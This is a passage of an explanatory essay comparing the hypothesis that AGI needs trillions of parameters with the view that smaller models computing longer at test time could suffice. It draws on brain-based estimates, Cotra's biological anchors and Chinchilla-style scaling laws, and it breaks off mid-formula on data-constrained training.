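# Whether AGI needs trillions of parameters or can be reached by smaller models that compute longer

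## The two hypotheses and the quantities they compare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. The systems closest to it today are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. A network's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Forecasters disagree about how large a network must be to match people. One hypothesis is that AGI requires trillions of parameters or more. The other is that a network of moderate size can reach AGI if it computes for longer on each problem, by writing out more reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best. The answer affects how much an AGI would cost to train and how many organisations could run a copy.

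### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. To produce a token, the model converts the text so far into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, with the parameters as the multipliers, to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so any knowledge the model uses without looking it up must already be stored in them. The model can carry forward the results it works out along the way only through the text and the intermediate numbers it computes from that text.

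In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Such a model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token. "Trillions of parameters" could mean either. The size hypothesis is much easier to defend if it means the total, which is the figure people usually quote.

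Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. The result is a base model, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described as autocomplete in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He also recalled being amazed that a little further training on conversation-like text turns a base model into an assistant that keeps its knowledge from pretraining.

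The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* as a loop in which the model generates candidate answers to a batch of problems, an assessor scores them, and training uses the scores to adjust the parameters. The assessor can be another model that has learned human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can be an automatic check that compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests on the program. Because the check needs only the outcome, nobody has to supply a worked solution for the model to imitate. Karpathy pointed out that a model can find solutions this way that a person might never come up with.

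Models trained like this usually write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain takes more computation. Writing a chain of thought is the most familiar kind of test-time computation, which is all the computation a model does while answering. Other kinds include generating many separate attempts and searching through partial solutions.

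### Strong and weak forms

Each hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, and evidence for the weak one can be quite poor evidence for the strong one.

- Strong size claim: no model below some trillions of parameters can be an AGI, however long it computes.
- Weak size claim: the first AGI will in fact have trillions of parameters, whether or not it needed them.
- Strong test-time claim: a model of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters can be an AGI if it computes long enough.
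- Weak test-time claim: extra computation lowers the size an AGI needs by some factor, which might be 2 or might be 1,000.

The strong claims contradict each other, but the weak claims can both be true. For example, a developer might build the first AGI with 5 trillion parameters and have it reason at length, because without the reasoning it would have needed 50 trillion.

An early estimate for the size hypothesis, and the best known, combines a very large model with a fair amount of test-time computation. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that language models lacked only scale, and estimated how many parameters a system would need to work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs. His answer, which he called extremely rough, was at least 10 to 100 trillion. He based it partly on comparisons with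 the human brain and partly on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks on which scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. (Barak cites one researcher's guess that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would give expert performance on 80% of those tasks.) To stand in for a person, the model would have to run once for every word thought as well as every word spoken, and it would probably need 10 to 100 attempts at an output, with some way of choosing among them. The estimate was nevertheless extrapolated from models that mostly answered without reasoning first.

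On the other side, Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a "platonic ideal" for AI: "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and every available tool. Altman says such a model would not need to hold much knowledge because it could reason, search and simulate its way to an answer, even if slowly and at some expense. Karpathy's version, the "cognitive core", has about a billion parameters. He thinks that in 20 years one could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, which would identify what it did not know and look it up. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports that Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, expects a truly intelligent system to be "much more compact than us" and to have read far less.

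Altman, Karpathy and Bach all favour small models, but only Altman relies mainly on long test-time computation. Karpathy expects models to need fewer parameters largely because of cleaner training data and distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Bach seems to have a better kind of learner in mind. A small AGI would therefore not necessarily show that test-time computation made it possible.

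### The smallest size and the first size

The question of how small an AGI could be is easy to confuse with the question of how large the first one will be. Patel made a similar distinction in the interview, asking first how big the core of intelligence has to be and then what size frontier models would be over time. Karpathy guessed at the size of the core but made no strong prediction about frontier models, because their size depends on how laboratories divide a limited budget between pretraining and everything after it.

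The first AGI will probably be larger than the smallest possible one, because a developer trying to get there soon will use whatever works and reduce the model's size later. Patel offered gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with roughly 20 billion parameters, as a precedent. Patel considers it far better than the original GPT-4, which Patel put at more than a trillion parameters. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the ratio between the two sizes is unconfirmed. If it is roughly right, the first model at GPT-4's level was far larger than that level required.

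This makes the strong size claim easier to refute than to prove. One working AGI with 200 billion parameters would refute it. A first AGI with 5 trillion parameters would confirm the weak size claim but leave both strong claims open, since someone might build a smaller version a year later. Repeated failures by small models cannot prove the strong size claim either, because the next training method might succeed. Proving it would require an argument that AGI depends on something small networks cannot store, or cannot compute however many steps they take.

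### What would count as AGI

Answering either question requires a way to tell whether a system is an AGI, but no agreed test exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold. If they are right, Astra's parameter count answers the question about the first AGI, but OpenAI has not published it.

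Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, the claim held only under those based on task performance. It was not supported under definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind also see no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI, and propose one based on ten cognitive faculties.

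The choice matters for size because definitions differ in how much a system has to know and in how long it may take.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the breadth of one educated person and divides cognition into ten domains worth 10% each. One domain is general knowledge, which covers only what most well-educated people have encountered, far less than their combined expertise. GPT-4 had already earned 8 of the 10 points for knowledge, and GPT-5 earned 9. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. This knowledge requirement gives little reason to think AGI needs trillions of parameters. Neither hypothesis offers an obvious remedy for the missing memory, because a larger model's parameters are still fixed while it answers, and a longer chain of thought is lost when the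 session ends unless something saves it.

OpenAI's charter sets a more demanding standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Meeting it requires the specialised know-how of many occupations, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. This favours larger models, unless a model can look up most of that know-how. The standard also limits test-time computation, because a worker has to be affordable. Barak judged that a system costing $1,000 an hour would be unlikely to replace people at scale.

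Doing original research, by contrast, favors longer computation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes the "Einstein test" he proposed in February 2026 as an indicator of AGI. A system would be trained only on what people knew by 1911, to see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff keeps the body of knowledge small, and one success would justify an enormous amount of computation, so if longer computation can replace size on any task, it should do so on one like this. A system that must match people at most or all cognitive tasks can't rely on these conditions, because some of those tasks depend on knowledge and others on reasoning.

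### Counting the computation

To trade size against time one needs a common unit. The usual one is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb, both from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, cover most purposes:

- A model with N active parameters spends about 2N FLOP on each token it generates.
- Training that model on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

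The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token because the network multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, derives this from two calculations made for each layer: how the error would change with the layer's inputs, and how it would change with the layer's own parameters. The first is needed to pass the correction back to earlier layers, and the second to adjust the parameters. Each calculation takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so training takes 6 in total, including the forward pass.

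Kaplan and colleagues worked with dense models, where all parameters are active. In a mixture of experts, training computation depends on the active parameters, so Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* treats it as roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that these contribute little in large models.

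The rules leave out the computation for attention, which can matter more. Attention is the step that relates each token to the ones before it, and the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it increases the 2N by a fraction of about L/(12d), where L is the number of tokens in the text and d is the network's width, the count of numbers that represent each token inside it. With a width of 10,000, plausible for a dense model of 100 billion parameters, a text of 10,000 tokens adds about 8%. The example that follows leaves out attention.

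A dense model of 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so writing 10,000 tokens on a problem takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. A dense model of 1 trillion parameters uses ten times as much compute per token, so it reaches the same total after 1,000 tokens. At one byte per parameter, however, the smaller model needs 100 gigabytes (GB) of memory for its parameters, while the larger one needs 1 terabyte (TB). The table adds a mixture-of-experts model and the compute needed to train each model on the same 10 trillion tokens.

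| Model | Tokens written | FLOP to answer | Memory for parameters | FLOP to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 100 billion | 10,000 | 2×10^15 | 100 GB | 6×10^24 |
| Dense, 1 trillion | 1,000 | 2×10^15 | 1 TB | 6×10^25 |
| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion total, 100 billion active | 10,000 | 2×10^15 | 1 TB | 6×10^24 |

Models that use equal computation don't necessarily give equally good answers. Only measurement can show whether the smaller model does as well with 10,000 tokens as the larger one does with 1,000, and the result may well differ from task to task. The smaller model could also use its 10,000 tokens for ten separate attempts of 1,000 each. This would take the same amount of computation, and the attempts could run in parallel, but something would then have to pick out the right one. A tool that does this, such as a proof checker or a test suite, is called a verifier.

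The training column understates the compute needed for the trillion-parameter dense model, since developers generally want to train larger models on more text. If D grows in proportion to N, 6ND grows with the square of N, so a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute to train. Using this scaling and 2022 prices, Barak estimated that training would cost about $50 billion for a 10-trillion-parameter model and $5 trillion for a 100-trillion-parameter one.

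## Estimates of the required size from the human brain

The largest estimates of the size an AGI would need come from the human brain, the only system known to manage the full range of human cognitive tasks. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by roughly 10^14 to 10^15 junctions called synapses. At one parameter per synapse, an AGI would need 100 to 1,000 trillion parameters. Even the lower figure is 5,000 times the size of gpt-oss-20b.

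Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) explains that neuroscientists often summarise a synapse with a single number, its weight, which describes how strongly a signal arriving there affects the receiving neuron. A parameter does a similar job in an artificial network. But estimating a parameter count from this similarity requires several assumptions, some of which could be off by a factor of ten or more.

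### What the synapse count assumes

One assumption is that a synapse stores about as much as a parameter. Developers usually store a parameter in 4 to 16 bits. Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues (2015) examined synapses from a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and estimated that they come in about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold about 59 terabytes, though a person's knowledge may use very little of that capacity.

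It is also unclear whether one parameter is equivalent to one synapse. A synapse's weight changes over several timescales depending on recent activity, and neurons communicate through chemicals that spread more widely, so an accurate model of a synapse might need several numbers. But artificial networks can reuse their parameters in a way that brains can't. An image-recognition network can apply one small set of parameters at every position in a picture, while the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Barak called the figure of 100 trillion parameters for the brain "rather hand-wavy", and saw no reason to expect an artificial network to have the same ability per parameter.

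An AGI may not need the equivalent of the whole brain. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Leaving it out lowers the estimate by less than that share suggests, because the neocortex, the outer layer that handles most language and reasoning, has around 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. But much of the neocortex deals with vision, touch and movement. If a tenth of it were enough for an AGI that works only in text, the estimate would fall to 15 trillion parameters, at one parameter per synapse. Nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough, and people may well draw on vision and movement when they reason about physical things.

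Finally, the synapse count is a requirement only if evolution came close to the smallest design that works. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which is some reason to think evolution did, since natural selection would have worked against a wasteful brain. But evolution could only modify what already existed, and it was limited to slow, noisy cells. The brain is clearly far from the minimum for some tasks, such as arithmetic, which a pocket calculator does better with a tiny fraction of the hardware.

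### From the brain's computation to a parameter count

Carlsmith avoided some of these problems by estimating computation instead of size. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people, and he consulted more than 30 experts. He mainly counted the signals crossing synapses each second and multiplied by the FLOP needed to model each one. In the simplest version, given in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), 10^15 synapses each carry about one signal per second and each signal takes one FLOP, for a total of 10^15 FLOP per second. Carlsmith allowed for different firing rates and up to 100 FLOP per signal, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

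He compared this with two other approaches. The first scaled up from artificial networks that perform some of the visual cortex's functions, and it gave weak evidence that the range was not much too low. The second used the brain's energy supply and physical limits on efficient computing to set an upper bound. He concluded that it was more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

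Carlsmith stressed that these estimates are loose. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and neuroscientists have had a map of their wiring since 1986, but as of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. He also pointed out that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

Carlsmith's figure does not imply any particular number of parameters, because he assumed as much memory as the computation required. By the rule of 2N FLOP per token, 10^15 FLOP per second could run a dense model of 300 trillion parameters at just under 2 tokens per second, or one of 100 billion parameters at 5,000 tokens per second.

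His colleague Ajeya Cotra took the further step to a parameter count. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. This is not quite the same target as AGI, but Cotra thought a single model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to qualify. Her main estimate went as follows:

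1. Start with about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain.
2. Multiply by 10, on the assumption that artificial designs are somewhat less efficient than natural ones. This gives 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second.
3. Estimate how hard each parameter works. In typical networks, each one accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network runs, and Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 runs per subjective second. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second.
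4. Divide 10^16 by this range, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.
5. Choose a central value. Cotra divided by about 30, partly because developers would try to keep the parameter count down, and got 3 × 10^14, or 300 trillion.

The result is close to the number of synapses, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the synapse count was an input to the estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of runs per second. Cotra based this number on how often synapses carry signals, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. That suits a model that processes about one token for each word a person would say or read, but not one that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. If a model ran 5,000 times in each subjective second, the same 10^16 FLOP would be enough for only 1 trillion dense parameters. Cotra noted that developers can choose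 how often to run a network, but for this estimate she assumed human speed. Her figure of 300 trillion therefore depends on spending the brain's computation on a large network instead of on many runs of a smaller one, and the two hypotheses disagree about that choice.

Cotra also gave examples of designs that don't fit her ratio. The chess computer Deep Blue did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many parameters but does relatively little computation.

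### From parameters to training computation

Cotra needed the parameter count mainly to work out how much training a model would require. She multiplied the FLOP per subjective second by the length of a "horizon" and by the number of horizons the model would have to experience. A horizon is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For grammatical English it might be one token. For the ability to learn new skills quickly, Cotra thought it could be months or years, because evolution had selected for that ability over whole generations. She estimated that the number of horizons grows as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8.

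Cotra's short-horizon case has a median horizon of 32 seconds and a median training requirement of 10^31 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per second, that is enough compute for about 30 trillion horizons. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the training would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced that year.

She also anchored the estimate to biology in other ways. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP, and multiplies it by about 1,000 to allow for less efficient learning. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans. The table gives her medians, and her weights as Epoch AI reports them. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

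| Anchor | Parameters | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation, short horizon | 3×10^14 | 10^31 | 15% |
| Brain computation, medium horizon | 3×10^14 | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Brain computation, long horizon | 3×10^14 | 10^38 | 20% |
| Genome | 7.5×10^8 | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Lifetime | Not specified | 10^28 | 5% |
| Evolution | Not specified | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor the least weight. She thought it would most plausibly hold if a transformative model needed only about 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, with a similar number of parameters, and could learn from short horizons. She considered such a small model quite unlikely, because it would mean that human designs were much more efficient than the brain. But many of the large language models that developers have built since have roughly 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

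Cotra revised parts of this in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050, whereas her original median was about 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative and come to see short-horizon training as more promising, and the field had advanced faster than she expected. She also noted that newer research had replaced her exponent of 0.8 with 1, so that training data should grow in proportion to parameters. This makes a brain-sized model even harder to train, because going from 100 billion to 300 trillion parameters would multiply the data by 3,000, compared with about 600 under the old exponent.

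Cotra has since revised her forecasts towards faster progress again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote that her forecasts for software engineering from that January already felt much too conservative. None of her revisions gives a new parameter count. A lower bar might allow a smaller model, but shorter horizons mainly reduce the training that a model of a given size needs.

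### Estimates that point to small models

The human genome contains much less information than the brain it helps to build. It has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Cotra's genome anchor assumes one parameter per byte, or 750 million parameters, and the same 10^16 FLOP per subjective second as her main estimate. Each parameter would then account for about 13 million FLOP per subjective second, compared with about 30 FLOP in her main estimate. This is an extreme case of a small model that does a lot of computation, although the extra computation would come from the network's design rather than a longer chain of thought.

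Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network soon. They would need to understand how the genome specifies a brain or find something equally compact, and existing training methods might not work on such a network. She also roughly tested the idea using mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She calculated that if genome size were what mattered, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $2 million in 2020. But researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills quickly.

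A more basic problem is that the genome describes a brain that has not yet learned anything. People store what they learn in their synapses, while a language model stores it in its parameters. A genome-sized AGI would have to get that knowledge from outside its parameters, as Karpathy's cognitive core would by looking things up.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure the learned part directly. He used experiments on memory for things such as text and pictures to estimate how quickly people take in and lose information. He also estimated how much information people would need to perform as well as they do. His estimates of what an adult retains in long-term memory came to around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, roughly what some experiments have found for language models, storing this would take half a billion parameters,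 200,000 times fewer than the lowest synapse count, 10^14.

Half a billion parameters would hardly be enough for an AGI, though. Landauer counted only what people could show they remembered, which leaves out much of what they use to see, move and reason. He speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them. His figure is also for one person, and an AGI that could do most jobs would need to know more. But at the same rate, the memories of a thousand people would fit in 500 billion parameters, even if none of them overlapped. Landauer's storage estimate is therefore a serious problem for the idea that human knowledge alone requires hundreds of trillions of parameters.

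Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reached a low estimate by a different route in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He argued that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what human-level AI needs, because engineers who understood the brain's learning methods could run them on a computer, and would need less computation if they found better methods. He started from Carlsmith's count of signals, adjusted it modestly downwards, and argued that the memory requirement was also surprisingly small. His estimate is of the hardware that would be enough once people know how to build such a system, so it concerns the smallest AGI, not the first one. It also assumes a system that learns more like the brain than today's language models do, so it lends little support to the idea that a small language model could reach AGI by reasoning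 for longer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further. Byrnes describes him as claiming that human-level AI at human speed needs "ridiculously little compute". Byrnes also mentions a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude higher than his own. Yudkowsky objects to Cotra's method because brains and computers use resources so differently that matching one quantity means little. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. This is a good reason to distrust the synapse count, but not much evidence for a low figure, since the same differences could make an artificial system need more than the brain.

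### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The synapse count describes the parts of a finished brain, the genome is a set of instructions for growing one, and Landauer measured some of what an adult brain has learned. A language model's parameters both store knowledge and carry out the processing, so none of these quantities corresponds to them exactly.

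Brains and language models also learn from very different amounts of data. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading. A person gets a few decades of experience and can't easily get more. One commenter on Cotra's update argued that humans may therefore have evolved larger brains than they would otherwise have needed, to learn as much as possible from that experience. If so, an artificial network could make up for having fewer parameters by training on more data.

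Another commenter agreed that a smaller model could reach the same abilities with longer training, but argued that the larger one would still learn faster from anything new, and that this is the kind of intelligence that matters for AGI. I find this the strongest remaining argument for brain-like sizes, at least if AGI includes learning as efficiently as people do. The argument is much weaker for an AGI that only has to perform well on tasks its developers can train it for.

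By Cotra's figures, a mouse's brain has about 10^12 synapses. At one parameter per synapse, a model with a trillion parameters would match a mouse's brain, and gpt-oss-20b would be a fiftieth of that size. Yet models of around these sizes write working software and answer specialist questions better than most people can, so the number of synapses in the human brain does not determine the size a model needs for these tasks.

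The same models do not show that so few parameters are enough for every human ability. A mouse quickly learns its way around an unfamiliar place and remembers it afterwards, while a language model's parameters stay fixed as it works. The abilities that models still lack could need far more parameters or only a different training method, and success on other tasks does not show which.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended the biological approach in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued that the method is useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI from a model much smaller than the brain would be consistent with an upper limit.

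Cotra's figures were also explicitly for a model built with 2020 methods. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the error in her dates to underestimating how fast those methods would improve. She expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 700 instead of 5. When the AI forecaster John Crox put measured growth rates into an updated version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander adds that the choice of anchor made little difference to the date, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out.

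This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it gives little support to the estimate of 300 trillion parameters. If the forecast date hardly depends on the choice of anchor, then a good date is hardly evidence for any one anchor's parameter count. The brain may show that a few hundred trillion parameters would be enough, but the strong size hypothesis is that a much smaller number would not be, and treating the brain as an upper limit abandons that claim.

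## What more parameters buy in pretraining

Most of the modern case for very large models rests on measurements of language models, not brains. It began to look compelling in May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was surprisingly good at picking up a new task from a few examples in its input. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as support for a general theory of how to reach AGI. Once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train larger and larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on so much material. Gwern thought it would be possible and useful to go to trillions of parameters, and judged by eye from GPT-3's graphs that many benchmarks would fall by 10 trillion. (Geoffrey Hinton joked that the answer to life,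 the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2^42.)

The scaling hypothesis is that scale is enough for AGI. It doesn't imply the strong size claim, that AGI needs trillions of parameters, because "scale" also covers data and computation. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still expect an AGI with 200 billion parameters and a great deal of training. The scaling laws address how much parameters contribute on their own.

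### The laws

Scaling laws predict pretraining loss. To calculate this loss, researchers run a model on text it has not seen, take the probability it gave to each correct token, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 1.69 means the correct token typically got a probability of about 18%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth power law as parameters, data or computation increased. When data and computation were not limiting, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by 5%. Larger models also reached any given loss with fewer training tokens. With ten times the computation, the best choice therefore seemed to be a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Large models over the next few years roughly fit this pattern. GPT-3, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher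 and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, showed that the large language models of the time were much too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. The team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the size that gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule. A training program makes smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, which made short training look worse than it was.

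The DeepMind team then tested the prediction with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of the subjects.

The team also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

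L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss.
- A/N^α is the cost of having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in the text.
- B/D^β is the cost of having trained on too little text.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They make the size term about 0.074 at 100 billion parameters, 0.034 at 1 trillion and 0.015 at 10 trillion. Even infinitely many parameters would lower the loss of a 1-trillion-parameter model by only 0.034, or 2% of the floor, E, so such a model has very little left to gain from size, at least as measured by loss.

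These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the points on a published graph, and found that the formula with the original constants did not fit them well. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. The new fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The size term barely changes, and is now 0.032 at a trillion parameters, but the data term at 20 trillion tokens falls from 0.077 to 0.028. The new constants also imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, whereas the original ones implied about 70.

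The floor is uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) estimates it at 1.89 to 1.91 from much of the same data. The floor also depends on the text. The fits in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) range from 1.37 for one dataset to 2.40 for another.

### The best size for a training budget

At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters trains on D = 20N tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes C = 120N² FLOP, so the best model size for a training budget of C FLOP is N = √(C/120) parameters.

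- For 10^26 FLOP, this is 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.
- For 10^28 FLOP, it is 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens.

If AGI takes 10^28 FLOP of pretraining and developers use dense models, the most efficient way to use that computation is to train a model with trillions of parameters. This is probably the best simple argument for the weak size claim.

The second figure is a long extrapolation, though. The largest run behind it was Chinchilla, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and small changes in the exponent make a large difference over four orders of magnitude of compute. If the best size grows as C^0.5, starting from Chinchilla, it reaches 9 trillion parameters at 10^28 FLOP. The exponent of 0.454 from DeepMind's own formula gives 6 trillion, and the 0.57 in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* gives 18 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best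 size grows more slowly at high compute budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating it.

### Why developers depart from it

The rule minimises loss for a given amount of training computation, but developers also have to run the model afterwards. A popular model can easily use more computation answering than it did in training, and a smaller model trained for longer saves money on every answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists how training data per parameter has grown: Gopher trained on about 1 token per parameter, Chinchilla on 20, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on about 1,875.

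The refitted formula gives a rough price for this. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.878. Smaller models can reach the same loss if they train on more text:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1× |
| 500 billion | 55 trillion | 1.4× |
| 300 billion | 230 trillion | 3.5× |
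| 200 billion | 3,800 trillion | 38× |
| 100 billion | Cannot reach it | – |

A model half the size can match the trillion-parameter model with little extra compute. Matching it with a fifth of the parameters is impractical, and a model with a tenth can never catch up, because its size term alone is larger than the trillion-parameter model's two terms combined. Replacing parameters with more text may work less well in practice than this suggests. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that formulas fitted by the Chinchilla method overestimated the benefit of extra text in such long runs.

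Mixture of experts instead favors larger models, because a developer can add total parameters without adding active ones. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law to such models at Amazon, using up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of training FLOP, the predicted loss kept falling as the ratio of total to active parameters rose, up to the highest ratio in their data, about 67 to 1 (98.5% of parameters inactive).

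Hardware set the limit, because very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so the same machines complete fewer useful FLOP. When Sarkar and colleagues instead fixed the hardware and time at four servers for five days, the best model was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. I think this is the strongest support the scaling laws give to the size hypothesis, provided that "trillions" means total parameters. It doesn't support passing each token through trillions of them.

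The supply of good text is another constraint. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 9-trillion-parameter model needs 180 trillion tokens, 12 times what Llama 3 8B used. If a developer has plenty of chips but not enough text, the obvious response is to go over the same text several times, and the Chinchilla formula treats a repeated token as if it were new. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of small models on repeated text and found that repetition eventually raises the loss, because the model starts to memorise. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the formula:

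P × R × N/U

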